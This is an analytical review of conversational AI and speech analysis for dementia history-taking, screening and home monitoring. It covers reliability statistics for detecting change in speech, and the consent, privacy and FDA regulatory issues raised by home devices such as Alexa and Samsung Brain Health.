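Patients gave longer answers to the agent than to the specialists. A patient said roughly 2,300 words to the agent when it took one topic at a time, and 1,100 to a specialist, estimated by multiplying turns by words per turn. The researchers suggest that patients kept their answers short in the clinic because they felt the time limits of an appointment.

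Relatives, however, contributed less in the agent interviews, where patients took about three turns for every turn a relative took, compared with one and a half with the specialists. Some relatives went along with the patient's account even though they seemed to disagree with it, then gave the specialist a different version. A few told staff that they had not wanted to upset the patient in a research interview that no doctor would use.

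Relatives might therefore speak up more if they knew the agent's interview counted. The team does not want to rely on this, so it plans a telephone version that interviews the patient and the relative separately.

*Automating collateral histories in dementia* (Harrison, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes LUMEN, a British system that turns an interview with the patient's carer into a structured summary for a clinician. So far the published test covers only 54 invented conversations, half acted out by clinicians and half written by GPT-4. A set of fixed rules then used the summaries to sort the cases into six diagnostic categories. The average score was 0.95, but the score for MCI was only 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harrison and colleagues say that these results do not measure real-world performance. A listing on Syfrah gives March 2026 as the start of a LUMEN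 trial that aims to recruit 60 people.

### An interview reduced to a label

In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and used a chatbot interview to classify people. They recruited 170 Americans aged 55 or over online and had them type answers to open questions about their work, family, friends and health. They analysed 153 participants, excluding those who failed attention checks or gave incomplete data. Before the interview, 53 of these had said they believed they were experiencing cognitive decline. The researchers tested whether the software could predict that answer from the interview. The study included no clinical diagnosis.

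The best of 18 language model set-ups classified 23 of 31 test participants correctly (74.2%), and the worst had an accuracy of 48%. Answering "no" for everyone would have got 20 right. A simple model that used only the answers to "What career path did you choose and why?" also got 23 right, but the researchers picked it after seeing the test results and warn that its score may be too high.

A model using questionnaires, a timed letter-comparison task and personality scores classified 27 of the 31 correctly. The comparison favours the questionnaires because some of them cover almost the same thing as the yes/no question, but the result is still a reason to ask people directly about specific changes, as in the Emory script.

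Gautam and colleagues also tried to predict the individual scores from the interviews. The text accounted for at most 22% of the variation in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, and 18% of the variation in scores on a questionnaire about changes in memory and judgement. It accounted for at most 6% on the letter-comparison task, the only objective test of cognition among these measures. The interviews were therefore modestly informative, and they seem to reveal more about how people see themselves than about how well they think.

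The label "probable perceived decline" also leaves out the most useful part of the interview, the specific incidents, so it gives the doctor very little to ask about. For example, the chatbot asked whether people get "turned around" in areas they used to know well. A doctor who learns that a man twice lost his way home from church last month can ask about driving, eyesight and what happened next.

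### Checking a transcript, and finding time to read it

In one of the Emory transcripts, a patient objected that they had already discussed driving, and the agent recalled two incidents the patient had described, one with a tyre on an expressway and another with a post at a gas station. A specialist who read this could raise driving at the start of the appointment.

A transcript also lets the doctor see the agent's mistakes. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues argue in *Towards Conversational Patient History-Taking*, slides for a 2026 conference talk, that an error by the model would appear as a missed or inappropriate question instead of a false clinical conclusion. This is largely true, but it assumes the transcript is accurate. In the study of Alexa commands described earlier, Whisper made far more errors with people who had dementia. Losing the word "not" can reverse an answer, and when two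 people share a microphone, the software may attribute a husband's words to his wife. The doctor would also need the original audio to check reliably for mistakes.

The bigger drawback is the time a doctor would need to read the transcript. Based on the average number and length of turns, an interview with a relative present runs to about 5,300 words with one topic at a time and 3,700 with the whole script. At 240 words a minute, these would take about 22 and 15 minutes to read, respectively. The specialists took a median of 25 minutes to take the history themselves, so reading the transcript and then asking further questions could save no time.

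For this reason, Breithaupt and colleagues propose giving doctors a short summary instead of the raw transcript. It would list the symptoms with examples and quotations, give a timeline, mark what was unclear or never discussed, and note where the patient and relative disagreed. But a doctor who reads only the summary has to trust the model's selection, partly as they would a risk score. If each statement were linked to its source passage in the transcript, the doctor could check the few that affect the diagnosis. The team lists summaries as a next step and has not yet tested whether they shorten appointments.

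A transcript also reveals far more than a score. It may contain two people's accounts of depression, delusions, falls and family quarrels. Separate interviews would let a wife speak more freely, but she may hold back again if her husband can read her account in a medical record. People calling from home may not have a private room to talk in. The researchers say that their lengthy research consent procedure would be impractical in a clinic. They leave open how long to keep the interviews, who should have access and what control patients should have.

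Someone also has to notice if a patient says something alarming. The Emory team read every transcript within 24 hours and found no emergencies or suicidal thoughts, but the participants knew that the interview was only for research. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study outside dementia care in which physicians watched every chat. They never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. An unsupervised telephone agent would need software that alerts staff immediately, and the Emory team has not yet worked out how such software could catch real emergencies without giving staff too many false alarms.

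## Automated calls to people with dementia, and how change is measured

Once someone has been diagnosed with dementia, they no longer need screening, but their family and doctor want to know whether they are getting worse, and how fast. Researchers at the UK Dementia Research Institute hope to find this out partly by automating routine calls that staff now have to make.

Serban and Vaidyanathan (2026) describe the plan in a protocol published on 1 December 2026. The institute's Care Research and Technology Centre works with people with dementia whose homes contain sensors. An automated service will handle some of the routine contact with these households, and software will analyse the speech. Deployment began in late August 2026, and data collection will continue until at least late February 2027. There are no results yet.

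### Why staff spend so long on calls

The calls come from remote monitoring, as an earlier study from the same centre shows. *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia* (David, Kolanko and colleagues, 2023) followed 82 people who measured their own blood pressure, weight, temperature and oxygen level at home. A monitoring team watched the readings on a dashboard from 9 am to 5 pm. When a reading crossed a threshold, the team followed a flowchart that began with contacting the person or a relative or friend.

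There were between 0.066 and 0.233 alerts per person per day, depending on the thresholds, or about 7 to 23 alerts a day for 100 people. If each alert took ten minutes, staff would spend between one and four hours a day on them, not counting time spent on faulty equipment.

The trial registry ISRCTN (2025) describes similar work in MinderCare, a separate study of 100 people with confirmed or suspected dementia. Its equipment includes door sensors, smart plugs and a mat that records sleep. Monitoring staff check each alert for a technical cause. If they find none, they pass the alert to a clinical team, which may contact the household.

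Serban and Vaidyanathan point out that staff have trouble deciding from the alert alone which calls matter most. An automated call could give them more information. Suppose a sleep mat sends no data one night. The agent calls to ask whether the mat is plugged in, and the man who answers says it is, but that he slept in his armchair because he couldn't stop coughing. The missing data looked like a technical fault, but his answer gives a nurse reason to ring him.

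This works only if his answer reaches the staff, so the researchers built their prototype in a test environment that simulates links to the alerts and staff dashboards.

People with dementia may give wrong answers. Someone with a fever may say she feels fine, and the software may close the alert. A drop in staff calls is an improvement only if staff are not also missing more illness. MinderCare will count the serious missed events it can identify and measure how long staff take to act on an alert. Both measures would also suit the call service.

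### A service first, a measurement second

The project has four stages: designing the service with the people who will use it, building it, connecting it to existing systems, and testing it in households. Clinical, operational and software staff have been reviewing versions of the service since December 2025. The first households get only the core functions, and the researchers will add features in response to feedback. They will measure how many people take up the service and keep using it, how usable it is, and how it affects staff workload.

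The speech analysis is less advanced, and the study will help the researchers develop algorithms for finding signs of decline rather than test finished ones. They can build on *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment*, a 2025 preprint that describes a model for predicting a person's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point cognitive test, from speech. Vaidyanathan and Barnaghi, who worked on the published version, list more pronouns, more disfluency and a less varied vocabulary among the signs of dementia. They see promise in combining such a model with conversational technology at home.

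In the group's earlier paper, *Discovering behavioural patterns using conversational technology for in-home health and well-being monitoring*, Raposo de Lima, Vaidyanathan and Barnaghi combined sensor data on people's activity at home with their conversations with a voice agent. They acknowledged that conversational agents had not yet been shown to have a direct impact on the people they were meant to support at home.

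Routine calls take no extra effort from participants, but a call about a broken router may produce little more than short replies such as "yes", "no" and "which light?". A participant's wife or daughter may answer instead, so the software has to identify the speaker.

Alerts also determine when many of the calls happen. If an alert about a possible infection triggers a call, the software records the person on one of their worst days. Someone who had three infections in the winter would then seem to have declined since the summer, even if their dementia had not changed. The researchers could avoid this by analysing only calls made on fixed days and including the same open question in each.

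### How steady is one person's speech?

To detect decline in one person, researchers need to know how much that person's speech varies when nothing has changed. They usually express this as reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliability of 0.7 means that lasting differences between people account for 70% of the variation in scores, and the other 30% is noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

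Hamrick, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Speech Features of Spontaneous Speech in Older Persons*, recorded 39 people with an average age of 81, ten of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Each person described three pictures, then talked about an important person and a meaningful place. The researchers calculated 16 features from typed transcripts and tested whether people who scored high on a feature in one task also scored high on it in a similar task.

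On average, the correlations were about 0.65 between pictures and between 0.50 and 0.61 for the two personal topics. Individual features varied much more:

| Feature | Reliability, pictures | Reliability, personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Filler words, such as "um" | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Nouns | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Pronouns | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Empty words, such as "thing" | 0.42 | 0.37 |
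| Uses of "the" | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The count of empty words, such as "thing" in place of "tart", was among the least reliable features, even though using them is one of the best-known signs of trouble finding words. This may be partly because the samples were short. The average picture description had only 220 to 290 words, so one or two extra uses of "thing" could change a person's score considerably.

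Hamrick and colleagues found similar reliability in people with and without MCI, but ten people are too few to establish this. With a group that small, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.92. Nobody in the study had a reported neurological condition such as dementia. All five recordings came from a single visit, so day-to-day changes in sleep could not affect the results. The researchers say that stability over weeks or months needs further study.

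van den Berg, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, tested a longer interval under more realistic conditions. Fifty people recorded themselves on a tablet at home on five days, then did it all again two to three weeks later. They described pictures and answered questions about their own lives, such as what they had done the day before. The researchers measured 11 acoustic features.

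With one recording from each period, only pitch reached a reliability of 0.75, which the researchers count as good. Averaging several recordings made every feature more reliable. But the frequency of long pauses, one of the more promising signs of decline, reached 0.75 only after five recordings, and only when people described the same picture each time.

Talking about daily life is the task most like a phone call, but its measurements were among the least consistent. When two recordings were averaged, only one of the 11 features had good reliability, compared with five when people described a new picture each day.

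However, a highly reliable feature is not necessarily useful for monitoring. Pitch is reliable largely because some people have deep voices and others have high ones, and a person's pitch can stay the same while their memory gets much worse. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) concerns the same problem in mental health, where a stable measure of someone's voice may reflect who is speaking more than how ill they are.

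### How much change is too much for chance?

Once researchers know the reliability, they can work out how far one person's score must move before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The usual formula is:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

Here r is the reliability and SD is the standard deviation of scores between people. The term SD × √(1 − r) is the typical error in one score. The √2 accounts for error in both the earlier and the later score. The 1.96 sets the limit that chance alone would exceed in only 5% of comparisons.

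With a reliability of 0.7, this gives 1.96 × 1.414 × 0.548, or about 1.5 standard deviations, which is a large change. In Hamrick's study, people described the Cookie Theft picture at an average of 139 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 21. An average speaker would have to slow down by 32 words a minute, to 107, for a single pair of recordings to count as good evidence of change.

Averaging several recordings at each point makes the error smaller. If k is the number of recordings, the reliability of their average is:

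reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For four recordings with a reliability of 0.7 each, this gives 2.8 / 3.1, or about 0.90. Using that value in the first formula lowers the threshold to about 0.86 standard deviations.

| Recordings averaged each time | Reliability | Threshold (SDs of the averaged score) | Slowing needed (words per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.52 | 32 |
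| 2 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 11 |

The last column falls slightly faster than the one before it because averaged scores have a smaller standard deviation. Four recordings halve the slowing needed, from 32 words a minute to 16.

This is the best argument for using automated calls to measure decline. A clinic can't easily see someone on four days in one week and four more in another, but software can call them that often. The choice of feature also matters a great deal. If averaging five recordings only just brings a feature's reliability to 0.75, as with long pauses in van den Berg's study, the formula implies a reliability of around 0.4 for one recording. Two single recordings would then have to differ by more than two standard deviations for the difference to count as real change.

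A smaller change does not prove that someone is stable. Even with four recordings each time, a real slowing of ten words a minute would usually go unnoticed. About one stable person in 40 will still appear to have declined at any one comparison, so frequent checks will produce repeated false alarms.

### Illness, new phones and getting used to the agent

Averaging works this well only if the errors are independent, meaning that a bad recording on Monday doesn't make a bad one on Tuesday more likely. In real homes, the errors will often be related. Someone with a chest infection may speak slowly and breathlessly in all four calls that week, and the average will be nearly as misleading as any single call.

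The formula can allow for this. If c is the correlation between the errors of recordings made in the same week, the threshold becomes:

1.96 × √2 × SD × √((1 − r) × (1 + (k − 1) × c) / k)

With four recordings, a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the smallest detectable change is 1.2 standard deviations of a single recording. That is 25 words a minute, compared with 16 if the errors were independent, so the correlation removes most of the benefit of the extra calls. Correlated errors also explain why reliability measured in a single visit can be too high. A bad night affects every recording made the next day, so the calculation counts its effect as a lasting trait of the speaker.

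A new device causes a different kind of error. If a daughter replaces her father's phone, every later recording may sound louder or clearer than the earlier ones. Averaging 100 calls will not remove this difference, and will only make a change that never happened look more certain. Van den Berg and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem because they gave no instructions about how far to sit from the tablet, which they suspect affected their loudness measurements.

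People's speech also changes as they get used to being recorded. Robin, van den Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the stability of dementia‐relevant speech measures*, analysed the five days of picture descriptions in more detail and found that people tended to say more on later days. Most other measures showed no clear change from day to day. Familiarity with an automated caller could instead lead people to say less. A woman who chats to the agent in September may have learned by December that short answers such as "yes, it's plugged in" end the call sooner, and this change could look like cognitive decline.

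The staged design makes this harder to deal with, because each feature added in response to feedback may change what people say. If the UK researchers replaced yes/no questions with open ones, as the Emory team did, everyone's speech would suddenly seem richer. The UK researchers could keep results comparable by asking one question, with the same wording and time limit, in every version of the service.

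Smart homes have an advantage here over a phone service with no other data. MinderCare's algorithms, for example, check for signs of infection and disturbed sleep. With similar information, the call service could set aside recordings from weeks when a person was probably ill, or at least analyse them separately. The team could also log every change of phone and, where possible, record a few calls on both the old and new phones.

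### Three interviews, at least six months apart

The reliability studies show how much speech varies over days or weeks, but reveal little about decline. A Taiwanese team, Liao, Wai and colleagues (2026), followed people for longer. In *Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection System Based on Unstructured Spontaneous Speech*, they interviewed 54 people, 28 in the healthy group and 26 in the MCI group, three times at least six months apart. Participants told a psychologist about important events in their lives, first freely and then in answer to detailed questions.

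The researchers' software converts the sound and words of each story into a set of numbers. It then subtracts the numbers for one visit from those for the next to get a "direction" of change. During training, the model learns to give similar directions to people whose diagnoses followed the same course, such as healthy at both visits or healthy and then MCI. It uses all three visits to classify each person as healthy or having MCI at the last one.

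The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with MCI above a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Free storytelling | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| One visit | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Three visits, without directions | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Three visits, with directions | 0.85 | 0.89 |

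Liao and colleagues kept all of one person's visits in the same part of the data, so the model was never tested on a voice it had trained on. Their result is therefore more trustworthy than the improvement Qi and colleagues reported from repeated Alexa sessions. Nearly half of the gain Liao and colleagues found came from having three visits to analyse, and the rest came from the directions. The size of each contribution is uncertain because the study included only 54 people.

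The study does not show that software can tell when an individual has got worse. Between consecutive visits, people's status stayed the same in 90 of 108 cases, went from healthy to MCI in ten, and went from MCI to healthy in eight. Assuming that each person's previous diagnosis still held would therefore have been right 83% of the time. The model, which had only the speech, was right 82% of the time from the free stories and 89% from the answers. The study does not report whether the model could pick out the ten people who declined, which would be a fairer test of monitoring.

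The eight apparent recoveries suggest that some of these labels, like the MoCA labels in the Alexa study, may depend on whether someone near the borderline was tested on a good or bad day.

The model's mistakes suggest that it was still largely comparing people with one another. It tended to wrongly flag healthy people who paused a lot or used a limited vocabulary, and to miss people with MCI who told stories well. Comparing each person with their own past should reduce both kinds of mistake.

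Liao and colleagues interviewed each person only once every six months or more, so they could not measure how much each person varied from week to week. The UK service could measure this in people with dementia by calling each person on four days in one week and four days a fortnight later, before much decline is likely. Another four calls six months later would show whose speech had changed by more than the threshold. The researchers could then check whether those people had also got worse on tests of memory and daily function, which MinderCare already repeats every six months.

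They would also have to follow up the people who stopped taking calls. In the study by David and colleagues, 37 of the 82 participants withdrew over nearly three years, most often because they moved into a care home. The people who decline fastest may withdraw before the second set of recordings.

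## Consent, bystanders and the law when a home device looks for decline

The households in the UK call study joined a research project with a published protocol, whereas a family that buys a monitoring device in a shop gets a screen of terms and an "Agree" button. In *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?*, Simon, Evans and colleagues (2022) used an invented case set in 2030 to explore the legal consequences.

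Janice is 77 and lives alone. Her daughter Maggie, who works in another city, buys her a speaker called the Amazon Hear. It analyses how Janice talks and uses the device, and produces a "speech report" that compares her with her own past and with other users. Over the next year, Maggie receives alerts that Janice's speech has changed and that she repeats questions. Maggie takes a printout to Janice's doctor, who refers Janice to a neurologist.

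Maggie also signs her mother up for a service that monitors her bank and credit card records, and hires a home care worker. Suspicious card charges soon appear, and Janice can't remember whether she made them. A neighbour notices bruises on Janice's arms. The care worker says they came from grabbing Janice to prevent a fall. When Maggie plays back the speaker's audio, she hears the worker yelling at Janice, followed by loud bangs.

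Companies already sell some of this monitoring. Samsung (2026) announced in April that its Family Care service shows adult children, just before they phone a parent, when the parent was first and last active that day. If the service detects no activity for a set time, the child can send a robot vacuum cleaner around the parent's home, look through its camera and speak through the device.

### What the family gains

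The speaker alerts Maggie to a change that she is too far away to see and that a doctor's short test might miss. It also gives the family a reason to bring up memory trouble. Simon and colleagues note that relatives are often reluctant to mention it, and that patients may hide it out of embarrassment or fear of losing their independence. Monitoring her bank cards or stove could let Janice keep shopping online and cooking when these would otherwise be too risky.

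The first two benefits depend on the speech analysis being accurate, which no study of everyday commands has yet shown. The others don't need speech analysis, since the bank service would have caught the card charges and an ordinary recorder would have picked up the yelling. Most of the harms arise even if the analysis doesn't work, because the speaker still records Janice and everyone who visits her.

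Simon and colleagues also consider sending alerts straight to a doctor, but doubt that the already strained geriatric workforce could handle them. In their story, the alerts go to Maggie. The next section covers which relatives and professionals older people would choose.

### Agreeing to terms that can change

Janice has to decide separately whether to have the speaker in her home, whether to turn on the speech report, and who may see it. She might want the speaker but refuse to turn on the report or let anyone see it. Simon and colleagues don't make clear whether anyone asked her about each decision.

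If a doctor tested Janice's memory in a clinic, she would know about the test and could ask questions or refuse. With the speaker, she more likely gets a long legal document that few people read. Simon and colleagues mention that about 22,000 people accepted a Wi-Fi company's terms that included 1,000 hours of community service, such as cleaning toilets.

Since Maggie bought the speaker, she may also set it up and press "Agree", but that would not mean Janice had consented. Even a daughter with legal authority to manage her mother's money doesn't necessarily have authority to let a company analyse her mother's speech.

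The company can also bundle the speaker's functions, so that Janice can't have music and weather forecasts without memory monitoring. It may be able to change how it uses her data just by notifying her of new terms. A software update could also make the speaker collect data that it didn't collect when she bought it.

These problems affect any customer, but cognitive decline adds another. Janice may understand everything on the first day and later forget that the speaker is listening, or that Maggie receives the reports. When the terms change, she may no longer be able to judge them. Simon and colleagues call this something of a paradox, because valid consent has to come before the decline, which may already have begun when consent is sought.

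Despite this paradox, some people with memory problems can still consent. A person with MCI can often understand a simple choice, and someone who can't follow a data-sharing agreement may still know that she doesn't want to be recorded in her bedroom. A company could therefore ask Janice to explain in her own words what the device listens for, who finds out, and how to turn it off.

The case is harder if Janice agrees in March, while her memory is good, and objects in October after forgetting why she agreed. Her refusal in October should normally be respected, although Maggie could argue that the March decision was better informed. Janice would lose some data of uncertain value if the speech analysis stopped, but continuing it would mean recording her at home against her wishes. The answer might be different for a fall alarm, because turning it off could leave her on the floor overnight.

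### Other people in the room

Simon and colleagues borrow the fishing term "bycatch" for data that a device collects about people it was not meant to monitor. The smart speaker could pick up the care worker flirting or talking to a lawyer on the phone. It could also analyse the speech of a roommate who never agreed to be assessed, and show Janice a report on the roommate's memory.

The mistake can also harm Janice. If the software attributes the roommate's decline to her, it may send false alerts about her and perhaps lead to a block on her bank transfers.

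A small amount of another person's speech can cause such a mix-up. Hamrick's participants described a picture at an average of 139 words a minute, and with four recordings at each date, the average would have to fall by about 16 words a minute to count as real change. Suppose Janice still speaks at 139, but two of her four later recordings are of a new care worker who speaks English as a second language, at 105. The average falls to 122, a drop of 17, so Janice would appear to have declined even though her own speech hasn't changed. Families often hire a care worker when they are already worried, so the timing would make the false result more believable.

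A care worker who objects to a smart speaker's microphone may lose the job, whereas a visitor can simply leave. Several American states, including California and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. The resident's consent, even if valid, may therefore not be enough. A family could tell applicants about the speaker before hiring anyone and turn it off during the worker's breaks and private calls.

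### Abuse reports and guardianship

The recording of the care worker is the best argument for recording bystanders, because without it Maggie might never have learned of possible abuse. But Simon and colleagues note that the yelling and banging are also consistent with the worker's account of preventing a fall.

If a home device records signs that an elderly person is being neglected, the company may have to report the recording. In 2022, 14 US states required "any person" who became aware that an elderly person was suffering neglect to tell the authorities. It is unclear whether a company becomes aware when its software stores a recording that no employee has heard, or only when the software flags it.

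A strict duty would push companies to search every household's audio for signs of abuse. The software would flag television dramas, family arguments and people with dementia who shout while being washed, and employees would have to listen to the recordings to check for actual abuse. With no duty, a company could hold clear evidence of violence and do nothing. It seems better not to require companies to search, but to require them to act when a customer or employee brings a recording to their attention.

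A report can also harm the person it is supposed to protect. In some states, a company that has data suggesting a user is impaired and lacks adequate care might have to report that too. The report could lead to an official visit or guardianship proceedings, in which a court decides whether someone else should make decisions for Janice. Guardianship can limit her right to make medical decisions, vote, manage property and choose where to live.

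Simon and colleagues warn that a person's statements to a digital assistant could be used as evidence of impairment because these proceedings are civil rather than criminal. If Janice asked what day it was four times in an afternoon because she was waiting for a visitor, her questions would look like memory loss in a printout.

The error rates reported to date are much too high for this use. One Sheffield model wrongly flagged a quarter of the healthy people it was tested on, even though they were doing set tasks. A court would need an independent clinical assessment, evidence of how Janice manages daily life, and the original audio so that her lawyer could check who was speaking. The recordings might also help Janice, for instance by showing that her speech had been steady for two years. But Maggie receives the reports, so Janice might not have that evidence in a dispute between them. Simon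 and colleagues warn that regaining full autonomy after a mistaken or borderline decision is difficult and expensive.

### Who has to protect the speech report?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on medical privacy, usually doesn't apply to the company that produces Janice's speech report, even though most Americans would probably consider the report medical information. HIPAA covers health plans, most health care providers, the clearing houses that process their transactions, and businesses that handle patient data for any of them. A company that sells a speaker directly to a family is normally none of these.

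HIPAA therefore protects the printout once Janice's doctor adds it to her medical record, but not the copy on the company's servers. If a hospital supplied the speaker and hired the company to analyse the speech, HIPAA would generally cover the company's work as well.

When HIPAA doesn't apply, a company has much more freedom to use or sell what it learns. Simon and colleagues give the example of a company targeting Janice with advertisements for dubious "memory aid" supplements. They don't think extending HIPAA to home devices would solve the problem, because Congress wrote it for clinics, where doctors and many other users of patient data already have separate duties of confidentiality.

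Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023 and in force for most companies since March 2024, covers health data that HIPAA leaves out. Its definition of health data includes information about a person's health that a company uses an algorithm to infer from other data, so a memory score calculated from requests for music would count.

Under the act, a company needs a person's consent to collect such data, unless it needs the data to provide a product or service the person requested. Sharing the data requires separate consent, with a similar exception, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. People can have their data deleted and can sue.

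This would address much of the small print in Janice's case, but the exception for requested services leaves a gap. The company could argue that the family requested memory monitoring when it bought the Hear, so the company did not need separate consent to collect data. Janice could reply that Maggie, not she, asked for it. The care worker's position is even weaker, because the act does not protect people acting in an employment context.

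The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data concerning health as a special category. Companies may not process it unless an exception applies, and for a consumer speaker the obvious one is the person's explicit consent. That consent must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. It may not be valid if a company makes an unrelated service conditional on consent to health analysis. The roommate would have the same protection as Janice, since the GDPR protects people whether or not they own the device.

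One GDPR exception covers people who can't consent, but only where processing is necessary to protect someone's vital interests. That exception would fit an unconscious patient better than a year of routine speech analysis. The regulation sets an age for children's consent to online services but has no comparable rule for adults whose capacity is declining, so national law largely determines how their consent is handled. The GDPR also wouldn't usually help Janice, an American using an American company's product at home.

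### When is a memory monitor a wellness product?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company has to show that a medical device works before selling it. The decision depends largely on the device's intended use, including how the company describes the product. In 2022, Simon and colleagues warned that a company might avoid review by presenting a cognitive assessment as a way for people to be aware of their mental acuity.

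FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, replaces the 2019 version. Under the policy, the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness. Its list of wellness purposes includes mental acuity, alongside sleep, fitness and weight. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes the new version as more flexible and links it to a shift in what the agency considers low risk.

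A wellness product may suggest that evaluation by a health professional could help. The message must not name a disease, call the result abnormal, give a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and the product must not send ongoing alerts meant for managing a disease. The table applies these rules to invented messages from Janice's speaker.

| Message | Likely to qualify as general wellness? | Reason |
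|---|---|---|
| "See how your speech varies from week to week, and keep your mind active" | Yes | Concerns mental acuity and mentions no disease |
| "Your speech is outside its usual range. A check-up may be helpful" | Yes, if the rest of the product also qualifies | Suggests a professional without naming a condition |
| "Your pauses are abnormal for your age" | No | Calls the result abnormal |
| "Your speech shows early signs of dementia" | No | Names a disease and amounts to screening |

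The same software could produce all four messages, so a company might avoid review by making its message vaguer. Maggie would then get an alert without being told what the software had found or how often it is wrong. The FDA states that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

None of the FDA's examples involves speech, so some uncertainty remains. The detailed restrictions on alerts appear in a passage about physiological measurements such as blood pressure and blood glucose, and a company might argue that word choice is not a physiological measurement. The basic definition would be harder to avoid, because it requires wellness software to be unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. An alert to a relative would not necessarily disqualify a product, since one of the FDA's examples is a food tracker that can notify a family member about unhealthy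 eating.

FDA review would not prevent every misuse. Simon and colleagues imagine a device intended for people aged 80 to 100 who live in homes of one or two people. It might fail in a crowded house, or if someone tried it on her 45-year-old sister.

### Samsung's Brain Health

Samsung's *[CES 2026] A Care Companion for Family Health and Safety* (2026), published the day after the FDA issued its policy, shows how much the wording matters. It presents Brain Health as a set of features to help detect dementia early. The system analyses speech, typing, walking and sleep, sends alerts to designated caregivers and recommends brain training.

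Elektronik Medical's *Brain Health* (2026) reports that Samsung calls its feature an early warning system and not a diagnosis. The FDA's policy on wellness products rules out screening for a disease as well as diagnosing one, and Samsung names dementia in its description, promises early detection and mentions "timely intervention". If Samsung sold the feature in the United States with those claims, it would not qualify as a wellness product.

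Samsung could seek FDA authorisation, as it has for other features, or describe Brain Health differently. Disclaimers alone can be confusing. For example, Samsung (2026) states that its FDA-cleared sleep apnoea feature is intended to detect signs of moderate to severe sleep apnoea, but states a few lines later that the feature is not intended to detect any medical condition.

Samsung's Brain Health does not appear to have launched. In December 2025, Android Authority's *Samsung 'Brain Health' could launch soon to detect early signs of dementia* (2025) relayed a Korean report that development was "virtually complete" and clinical validation was under way. Five days later, the same site's *Samsung says Galaxy wearables will soon help detect early signs of dementia* (2026) reported plans for a beta version in selected markets but gave no date. Samsung's list of health features for the watches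 it announced in July does not include Brain Health. 황's account of a September briefing in Seoul, *부모님 약 드셨나, 활동량 줄었나”⋯삼성 헬스, '커넥티드 케어' 강화* (2026), does not mention it either, though the briefing was largely about sharing parents' health data with their children, with consent.

The published evidence for the voice part of Brain Health is thin. In September 2025, Samsung (2025) described two conference studies, one of typing patterns and one of walking. It said both performed comparably to hospital screening tests for dementia, but gave no accuracy figures or participant numbers. It also said voice data could be used to assess language and short-term memory, for example by having people recall and repeat short sentences. That example is a set task, whereas Brain Health is supposed to work in the background, using people's everyday speech.

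A larger study with the University of California, San Francisco, may help with other measures. Samsung (2026) says that recruitment began early this year, with a goal of 1,000 adults, 200 from each decade of life between 40 and 89. Participants wear a watch for a year and take cognitive tests on a tablet three times. The listed measurements include heart rate, sleep and step counts, but not voice. Some participants also play games designed to improve cognition, which could make decline harder to see. Few people in their forties are likely to decline measurably in a year, so the older groups will provide most of the useful information.

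According to Android Authority's January report, Samsung's devices would check for slurred speech when people talk to its assistant, Bixby. Slurring is more typical of Parkinson's disease or a stroke than of early Alzheimer's. Sudden slurring is an emergency, so a gentle message suggesting a check-up would be the wrong response. Any product that monitors speech for slurring needs a separate urgent warning, which would take it well beyond general wellness.

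### What Amazon did with recordings

The value of a privacy promise depends on what the company does with recordings after it sells the device. In May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings for longer than it needed them. They said Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and even then failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases.

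The government argued that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from adults'. Amazon disputed the allegations but agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data and change its practices.

Recordings of older people with speech changes could be valuable for the same reason, since recognisers make more mistakes with their speech. But much of the case rested on a law protecting children under 13, and no equivalent federal law protects recordings of adults with dementia. Janice would have to rely mainly on general rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, and on state law.

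Deleting audio may not be enough, because a transcript of "Alexa, remind me to call the memory clinic" reveals more about Janice's health than the sound of her voice does. A deletion button should remove the audio, the transcript and any score calculated from them, including, where possible, scores already sent to Maggie's phone.

In March 2025, Amazon withdrew "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option that let an Echo convert speech to text itself and send Amazon the text instead of the audio. The option had been available only on three Echo models, to US customers who used Alexa in English. Amazon said that new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud.

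Customers who had chosen the option were moved to a setting under which Amazon receives the audio but does not save it after processing the request. Someone who bought an Echo for an older parent because the audio stayed in the house could have lost that protection after the sale, while the parent was becoming less able to understand the change. A customer who objected could stop using the device, but a person with dementia may have spent months learning to use it.

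### Do technical safeguards solve the problem?

Simon and colleagues doubt that traditional regulation can keep up with home monitoring, and argue that technical solutions may be more powerful than laws that are hard to enforce. But a company can remove a technical safeguard with an update, and Amazon has already withdrawn one such option. Technical safeguards and laws work better together, with the law requiring companies to keep the protection that customers bought.

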